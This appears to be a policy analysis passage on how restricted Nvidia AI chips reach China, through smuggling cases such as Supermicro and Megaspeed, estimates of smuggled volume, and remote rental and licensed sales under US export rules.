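The MATCH Act deals mostly with chipmaking machines. AI chips pose a different problem because a company in Singapore or Thailand can buy them and send them on to China. Smuggling, the best-known kind of diversion, means physically bringing restricted chips into China in breach of US law. Some diverted chips go elsewhere. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, for example, identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong.

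Renting chips located outside China is not smuggling, because the chips never cross China's border. An AI model rarely shows whether its developer used smuggled chips or rented ones. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but those signs fit smuggled and rented chips equally well.

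Server builders and distributors legally resell Nvidia's chips all over the world, so reselling is not in itself smuggling. Inside China, people can legally buy and sell even the restricted chips, because the ban is American law, not Chinese law. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* drew on dozens of sales contracts and company filings to describe a large and fairly open market.

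Someone has to break US law to get a chip into China, but after that a reseller can advertise it, sign a contract for it and deliver it to a large data centre without worrying about the Chinese police. This helps smugglers a great deal, and it also lets researchers count sellers and read purchase records, which would be impossible for most illegal goods.

### From the maker to a Chinese buyer

A smuggled chip usually passes through several companies. Nvidia sells it to a server builder such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus, which typically puts eight GPUs in one machine. The builder sells the server to a distributor or cloud company, often in Southeast Asia. That intermediary, or a broker working with it, sends the server to China, where a reseller sells it to the company that will use it.

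CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two versions of this chain as the most likely at large scale. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large quantities directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-export some of the chips. The cloud company is probably harder to catch, since it has a good reason to order thousands of GPUs and can show visitors some of them running.

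Nvidia can check the server builder, and the builder can check the cloud company, but neither can easily see where a server goes after delivery, so each has to rely on its customer's word. An intermediary can therefore present itself as the final user, and the real buyer tends to be missing from the records.

The size of an order can still reveal smuggling. Grunewald observes that in most known cases, an obscure company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and got them anyway.

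### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers built by Supermicro, an American company. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, its co-founder and a board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be the final user, and that large numbers of them went to China.

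The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought. Prosecutors give a figure for only part of what reached China, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say in the indictment that the company diverted most of its orders.

Thailand's limited data centre capacity supports them on that point. According to Grunewald, the buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm whose servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

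If the allegations are true, some people at Supermicro knew where the servers were going and hid it from the company's compliance staff. Prosecutors say the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replica servers for Supermicro's auditors to inspect, and reused some when US officials came. An audit that counts machines without testing them is therefore weak evidence that the chips are still on site.

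No jury has ruled on these allegations yet. Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, but Sun signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). On 8 December, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese electronics executive Shuwei Shao. Shao and Chang are at large, and Liaw is awaiting trial (The Korea Times, 2026, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*).

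Supermicro says that the employees broke its rules and that it is cooperating with investigators, according to eNCA's *Three charged with sneaking Nvidia AI chips from US into China*. Taiwan brought its own case in August against nine people accused of helping to forge documents. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

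Sun's plea agreement makes it more likely that a smuggling scheme existed, but it doesn't settle how many servers reached China.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, is much less clear. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

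Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it did not say how many it found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

Nvidia's second count may be right. A fast-growing cloud company can easily have servers in storage while it waits for space and electricity. But the missing chips would have cost more than $1.5 billion, and a company that rents out computing power loses money every day it leaves them unused. Nvidia could help by publishing the number of chips it found in each place.

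Nvidia is also not a neutral source. It sold Megaspeed the chips, and Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Prosecutors are investigating her alleged involvement in the smuggling but have not charged her.

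Huang's account became more cautious in early December. On the 1st he told House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In his written statement to the Senate two days later, he said only "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). At the Senate hearing, Huang also acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He had insisted for years that there was no evidence of this.

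The 8 December indictment connects Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses the defendants of diverting servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Farrell reports one alleged deal in which Liaw had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed.

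A thousand servers with eight GPUs each would hold 8,000 chips, so that deal alone could not explain a gap of 50,000. Those 8,000 might not be among the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed is known to have imported, because another company bought them. The indictment charges three men but not Megaspeed.

There is less evidence for a much larger allegation. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald notes that nobody knows how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

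The main cases therefore differ widely in both size and proof:

| Case | Chips | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments linked to Alice Huang | about 240,000 | Two unnamed people; no charges against her |
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | US indictment; one plea agreement, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
| Megaspeed | up to 50,000 | Nvidia's first audit; Nvidia later said it had found substantially all, and Megaspeed denies smuggling |
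| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | about 10,000 | Prosecution in Singapore; its chief executive pleads not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |

The best-proved case in the table is, unsurprisingly, also the smallest, since prosecutors take years to finish a large case and large-scale smuggling only began around 2024. Anyone estimating the total therefore has to rely mostly on claims that no court has confirmed.

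### Purchase records and customs data

Chinese and Southeast Asian records provide evidence independent of American investigations. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars and came from companies without recognised credentials. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

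C4ADS used trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-GPU server.

These amounts are tiny next to the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and says its findings almost certainly understate the total. The findings are good evidence of who gets chips in China, but not of how many China gets. BIS would almost certainly refuse a licence for a university that works on weapons, and 56 chips may be plenty for a laboratory that wants to run simulations or adapt an existing model.

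Customs data can cover much larger flows. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One explanation for the $3.2 billion gap is that exporters misdescribed the servers when they left Malaysia, while importers declared them correctly in China because they had no reason to hide them there.

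The gap may also have innocent explanations. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so a Malaysian server that travels through Hong Kong can appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Still, $3.2 billion, the size of the gap, would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case.

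Since 2025, Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips. In October 2026, it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were bound for another Asian country, which officials did not name. The seizure was worth less than half a percent of the gap in the trade figures.

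### How Epoch AI reaches 660,000

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. It combines two separate estimates, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips on sale inside it. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The first estimate works like this:

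smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of the allegations that is correct ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Epoch starts with a list of court cases and press investigations that covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second number is higher because many of the chips are Blackwells, which are faster than the H100. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up almost nine-tenths of the total.

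Epoch then reduces the total to allow for false claims and for chips that never arrived. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It also subtracts about 20 percent overall for inaccurate reporting.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that journalists or investigators have found. Epoch uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a footnote gives the top of the range as 60. No one has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch based its estimate partly on other offences, where research has found detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can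 usually find the earlier deals too.

The result depends heavily on this one assumption. The table below repeats the calculation using the middle of Epoch's ranges for everything except the detection rate and Megaspeed's missing chips. Results are in H100-equivalents.

| Detection rate | No missing Megaspeed chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 million | 1.53 million | 1.97 million |
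| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 50% | 220,000 | 310,000 | 390,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

Epoch's full simulation draws thousands of random values from each range and gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The shortcut gives 610,000 with the same central assumptions.

The Megaspeed dispute has a large effect on Epoch's estimate. At a detection rate of 25 percent, Epoch multiplies every known case by four to account for the unknown ones. The most likely number of smuggled Megaspeed chips, after the discounts, was 45,000, so the estimate falls by 180,000 if Nvidia really did find all of Megaspeed's chips.

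Large and small cases probably don't have the same detection rate. Multiplying the Supermicro case by four assumes that three more operations of that size went unnoticed. A $2.5 billion scheme involves many people and a lot of hardware, so it should be easier to discover than a broker with 60 chips. This would make Epoch's estimate too high.

However, the alleged 240,000 chips linked to Alice Huang were not on Epoch's list. If they matched Epoch's average mix of chip types, they would equal about 340,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the cases on the list combined. If even half of that allegation is true and separate from the other cases, at least one very large operation had gone unnoticed.

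### Counting sellers in China

Epoch's other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. In the summer of 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Based on this sort of reporting, Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

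The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers in 2024 and 1,600 chips per seller, or 120,000 chips in total. This leaves out buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a reseller. Epoch estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through the market, and dividing by this share raises the total to a little under 150,000. A few very large sellers could push it much higher. Across both years, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

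Sellers' claims are weak evidence of how many chips are smuggled, because a reseller can advertise chips it only hopes to obtain, and several resellers can advertise the same shipment. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warned that the figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

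Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips because court cases give definite quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is close to the higher of the two estimates because both methods occasionally produce very large numbers. Averaging mixes those into more of the results, which pulls the median up.

Averaging also narrows the range, raising the low end to 290,000, which is above the low end of either method. That would be reasonable if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but some of the same brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers on sale in China probably came from the Supermicro scheme. The uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

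### How independent are the estimates?

Two earlier estimates were lower than Epoch's. CNAS estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that result to estimate the number for 2025. Epoch added the two for comparison. The figures are medians, so the yearly figures do not add up exactly to the total.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, both years | H100-equivalents, both years |
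|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

About half of the difference in H100-equivalents comes from the number of chips, and the other half from Epoch's assumption that smugglers carried more of the newer, faster models. Decent evidence supports this assumption, since the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both describe large numbers of B200s, a type of Blackwell chip.

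The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch took its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and their sales from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical reseller sells, all three estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. The researchers also know each other's work well. Epoch thanks Zakaria and Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, for their comments.

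Some other published figures are not separate estimates either. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reported that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's AI training capacity in 2024, but that figure also came from Grunewald. CNAS had estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

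Epoch's list of missing chips is the part of its analysis that relies least on CNAS, and the Malaysian trade gap comes from a different kind of data. Both suggest that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents have been smuggled. The total is unlikely to be below 100,000 unless the Supermicro case collapses and the trade gap turns out to be an accounting problem. A total above a million is possible but would require several large smuggling operations that are still unknown.

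### Do tighter rules increase smuggling?

When the United States bans a chip that it used to allow, some of the legal trade is bound to continue illegally. The ban's success therefore depends on how much of the lost supply smugglers replace, not on whether smuggling increases.

The ban on Nvidia's H20 from April to July 2025 is the best available test. In May, several Chinese distributors began offering B200s to data-centre suppliers, according to the Financial Times. Chips worth more than $1 billion were smuggled during the ban, and Epoch estimates the total at about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s.

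Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s in the roughly five quarters before the ban, or about $3.6 billion a quarter. Even if the ban had caused all of the smuggling, the black market would have replaced less than a third of the lost trade by value.

Measured by computing power, however, the smugglers delivered almost exactly as much as legal H20 sales, which had averaged 44,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. B200s calculate so much faster than H20s that a few can match many. But the H20's main strength was its fast memory, which helps in running models, and 24,000 smuggled chips could not come close to replacing the memory in the nearly 300,000 H20s that Chinese companies had been buying each quarter. The ban probably did more to limit how many users Chinese companies could serve than how fast they could train new models.

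It is also unclear how much of the smuggling the H20 ban caused. The B200 was new in early 2025 and had never been legal to sell in China, so buyers would have wanted it in any case. The alleged Supermicro scheme had begun in 2024. When the United States lifted the ban in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, which suggests the ban had some effect. But China soon restricted H20 imports, and Epoch could not tell whether smuggling then recovered.

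Looser export controls would probably reduce smuggling without ending it. Smugglers mostly bring in the best chips available, which few supporters of looser controls want to sell to China. By Epoch's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025 while their combined computing power tripled, so the average smuggled chip became more powerful.

### What black-market prices suggest

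The price of smuggled chips shows how hard they are to get. If the controls made them very scarce, buyers would bid the price far above Nvidia's. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which is lower than one might expect. One broker charged even less, selling 4,800 chips with a list value of $180 million for $230 million, a mark-up of 28 percent. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

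A 28 percent mark-up is modest for a product that is illegal to export to the buyer, which suggests that sellers were not very worried about being caught. At that mark-up, large buyers may have paid little more than their American competitors.

These prices are mostly from 2024, and the market seems to have tightened since. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese buyers as willing to pay almost any price. This suggests that smugglers can no longer supply everyone who wants to buy, but it does not prove that enforcement has improved, because demand for computing power has grown everywhere.

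### What smuggling can and cannot replace

Smuggling weakens the controls most obviously by adding to China's computing power. Smuggled chips provided about a third of that power at the end of 2025. Smuggling also gives Chinese developers chips that no one can legally sell them. American officials can allow China to have the H200 but not the B200, but this has little effect on a company that can buy the B200 from a reseller in Shenzhen.

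Smuggling also undermines BIS's control over who buys the chips. A licence lets BIS approve a bank and refuse a weapons laboratory, whereas a reseller has no reason to ask who the buyer is. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced are a small example. In a more serious one, prosecutors say some of the diverted servers went to customers with ties to the Chinese military. They also say that Shao owns a company that develops components for missiles and radar. For anyone who cares mainly about the controls' military purpose, a few thousand chips in military use may matter more than several hundred thousand in commercial data centres.

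The black market is also a poor substitute for legal supply because it is small by the standards of the largest AI companies. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, compares an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled over two years to the number in one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers. American companies are building several of these at once.

The smuggled chips are also scattered among many owners, while training a large model works best with tens of thousands of identical chips in one place. In 2024, one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The alleged Supermicro scheme was far bigger. A large buyer could perhaps have collected enough chips for a large cluster by 2025, but nobody has shown publicly that one did.

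Lack of manufacturer support is a smaller obstacle for chips than for chipmaking machines. But in a cluster of many thousands of chips, some fail every week, and an owner of smuggled chips cannot simply return them under warranty and has to buy spares on the black market.

A rich company can pay the mark-up on smuggled chips, but the uncertain supply may be a bigger problem. A company that wants to open a data centre next autumn needs to know that 50,000 chips of the same model will arrive by summer, and no smuggler can promise that when one arrest might stop the whole supply. Large Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips in Malaysia, which is far more convenient than smuggling but leaves them more dependent on others.

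## Legal access: rented computing power and licensed sales

An export control fails at its purpose if companies can legally get what it is meant to withhold. Since 2022, Chinese companies have had two large legal sources of American AI chips, which would remain even if customs officers caught every smuggler. They can rent chips that stay outside China, and they can buy whichever chips the US government allows at the time.

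### Renting a chip that never enters China

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, installs them near Johor and rents them to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. ByteDance's engineers in Beijing send their data and code over the internet, train a model on the chips and download the result, all without any chip entering China.

Until November 2026 this was generally legal, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. It was legal because of how BIS defined an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. At that time nobody was renting machines that could train a model close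 to modern AI models.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using the chips remotely and having them. He is mostly right about companies training commercial models. But the owner of rented chips can end the contract, and the US government can order it to. A Chinese weapons laboratory also has good reason not to run its simulations on a foreign company's computers. Renting therefore probably undermines the aim of slowing Chinese AI more than it undermines the narrower military aim.

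### Three hard cases

The Malaysian company is a hard case because it has nothing to hide. Before November 2026, the sale would have needed no licence even if Nvidia had known that ByteDance would use all 10,000 chips.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates, including ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary. The requirement became less clear in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme for licensing chip exports worldwide. The scheme overlapped with the 2023 requirement, so a seller could argue that both had lapsed. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used this opening to buy Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia.

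BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to settle the matter. The law firms Crowell & Moring (2026) and Greenberg Traurig (2026) both read it as confirming that the 2023 requirement remained fully in force. BIS called the guidance a clarification of existing law, which implies that any unlicensed sales to subsidiaries during the previous year were illegal. A seller accused of making such a sale would presumably argue in its defense that BIS took a year to clarify the rule.

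Under the guidance, ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy 10,000 Blackwell chips without a licence, but it could still rent that many from a nearby company.

A nominally foreign company that depends on its Chinese customer is harder to classify. Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling investigation, rented chips to Alibaba. Alibaba also reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, according to Grunewald. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the company's directors were based in China.

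A lender is not normally a parent company, so the loan alone would not have made Megaspeed Chinese under the headquarters test. But Alibaba could have financed Megaspeed, used its chips and had a claim on the business if it defaulted, which would have given Alibaba most of the benefits of ownership. If Alibaba had taken over the collateral, a Chinese company would have owned the chips and the licence requirement would have applied.

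A chip seller may also struggle to find out who owns its customer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used corporate records to map the ownership of an importer that had bought $4.6 billion of chips. Few sellers will investigate a large customer so thoroughly when they could lose the sale because of what they find.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this problem by restricting exports based on who uses the chips as well as who owns them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A sender that knows the Johor company will rent that much computing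 power to ByteDance therefore needs a licence, whether or not Alibaba has lent the Johor company money.

The rule does not treat renting itself as an export, but BIS still regulates the movement and use of the chips. The duty to get a licence therefore falls on the company that ships or transfers them. It can also fall on a data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later switches to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. The requirement also covers chips installed in foreign-made servers.

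"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. A cluster of 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that a large modern training run takes, but it could supply the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in about five months. The limit therefore prevents a Chinese company from renting enough computing power in one place to train a leading model, but still allows useful research.

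BIS counts linked data centres together, so a supplier cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster between connected buildings. Unlinked sites each get their own allowance, so one hundred of them could hold 76,000 H100s. These sites would be of little use for training a large model, which needs constant communication between chips, but they could run a finished model for users well.

The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers especially risky. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, unless the data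 centre will rent significant computing power to ByteDance.

BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives governments such as Malaysia's a reason to check data centres that BIS staff will rarely see.

### What it leaves open

| How a Chinese company gets computing power | Does the supplier need a licence since 19 November 2026? |
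|---|---|
| Its foreign subsidiary buys the chips | Yes, as since November 2023 |
| It rents more than 12 million TPP in a foreign data centre | Yes |
| It rents less than that in a foreign data centre | Only if the shipment needs one because of its destination |
| It rents chips abroad for commercial recommendation systems | Only if the shipment needs one because of its destination |
| It rents chips in the United States | No |

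Chinese customers can still rent computing power from data centres in the United States because the rule covers only exports, and transfers within foreign countries. Nvidia exports nothing when it delivers chips to a data centre in Virginia, even if every customer there is Chinese.

There are arguments for letting Chinese companies rent computing power in the United States. Washington can monitor a data centre on its own soil more easily than one abroad, and can cut off access faster. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because they fear American intelligence collection. But renting in the United States still gives them computing power, and companies that lose their suppliers in Malaysia may decide to accept the risk.

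Closing the remote-access gap would probably take a new law. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled chips. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and Carnegie reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of such broad authority over an international service. The Act is not among the three chip measures in the negotiated defence bill.

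The exemption for recommendation systems may prove more important. These systems choose which videos or products a user sees, and BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat as advanced AI models. That is probably true, but the same GPU can run a recommendation system and train a language model on the same day. ByteDance and Alibaba both run huge recommendation systems and develop leading AI models, and an outsider would struggle to tell which purpose a rented cluster was serving.

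BIS will also review licence applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that it applied to most chip exports to China before 2026. If it approves most of them, renting could continue much as before, with more paperwork. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule has had little time to reduce existing rentals.

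Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Whether those statements are correct could decide a court case, since many companies signed contracts while BIS's 2009 opinion was still the clearest guide. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so BIS now has to interpret and enforce a text it did not write, which may add to the legal uncertainty.

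### How much computing power China rents

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that data centres in the United States provide about 13 percent of China's remote access (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The group attributes most of that to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

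These figures give a rough total for the computing power China rents worldwide. Each of those Blackwells is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit calculations, so 60,000 of them equal about 140,000 H100s. If that were the whole 13 percent, China would be renting the equivalent of a little over a million H100s. The true figure would be higher because other companies also rent in the United States. But the range for ByteDance is so wide that the total could easily be half or double this.

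A million H100-equivalents would be nearly as much as China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. This broadly fits Grunewald's view that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power.

Rogelberg reports an estimate by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis that Chinese investment in American data centre computing will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At about $40,000 each, 60,000 Blackwells would cost only $2.4 billion, and even 200,000 would cost $8 billion. SemiAnalysis may be counting buildings and the full value of multi-year contracts, or the estimate of chip numbers may be too low.

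SemiAnalysis also expects large Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. It published this forecast after the November rule, so it evidently does not expect the rule to end the business. But some of that space could hold Chinese chips or chips for recommendation systems.

Rogelberg notes that some of ByteDance's American rentals may not support Chinese AI development, since the company still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's US business. Counting every chip rented by a Chinese company toward China's AI effort therefore overstates the problem somewhat.

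### The H20 goes and comes back

The US government has also allowed Chinese companies to buy some American chips outright. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. The chip's TPP is about 2,400, half the main limit, and the thresholds did not cover memory speed. In April 2025 the government closed this gap with a letter to Nvidia rather than a public rule. The letter required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

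In July the government said it would grant licences after all. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the United States 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

By then the Chinese government had become the larger obstacle. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including hidden ways to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, it had sold about $4.6 billion of them before the licence requirement took effect.

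### The terms for the H200

The H200, which Trump cleared for sale to China in December 2025, has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) and faster memory. It is about 44 percent as fast as a B200, so a buyer with enough space and electricity could match 1,000 B200s with about 2,300 H200s.

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security sets several conditions for case-by-case review:

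- The chip's TPP must be under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits and the B200 meets neither.
- The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply. It may send China no more than half the computing power that it has shipped to US customers in the same product.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.
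- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. This detour also lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

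The screening condition is the weakest. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, BIS anticipated that Chinese cloud companies would rent out H200s and made them responsible for keeping blacklisted users out. BIS also requires applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. But the condition relies on Chinese cloud companies to refuse service to Chinese military suppliers for the US government, and American officials have little chance of checking whether they do. BIS could deny a company future licences, but that would deter it only if it expected to get more chips.

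Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. At around $30,000 each, that is $1.2 billion of sales and perhaps $300 million for the US government. Chinese companies were probably renting more than 20 times as much computing power abroad.

Beijing is again part of the explanation. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents the H200 was not permitted, and that the government had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, the government reportedly approved several hundred thousand of the chips for a few large internet companies. If Grunewald is right, most of those never arrived. American conditions and slow licensing must account for some of the gap, but nobody outside the two governments and Nvidia can say how much.

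### The argument for selling

Huang and some Trump administration officials argue that the United States gains by selling China good chips while withholding the best ones. Their case combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

The most important argument for licensed sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted them "addicted" to American technology. Developers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time and causes errors. The dependence is real, at least for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and returned to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

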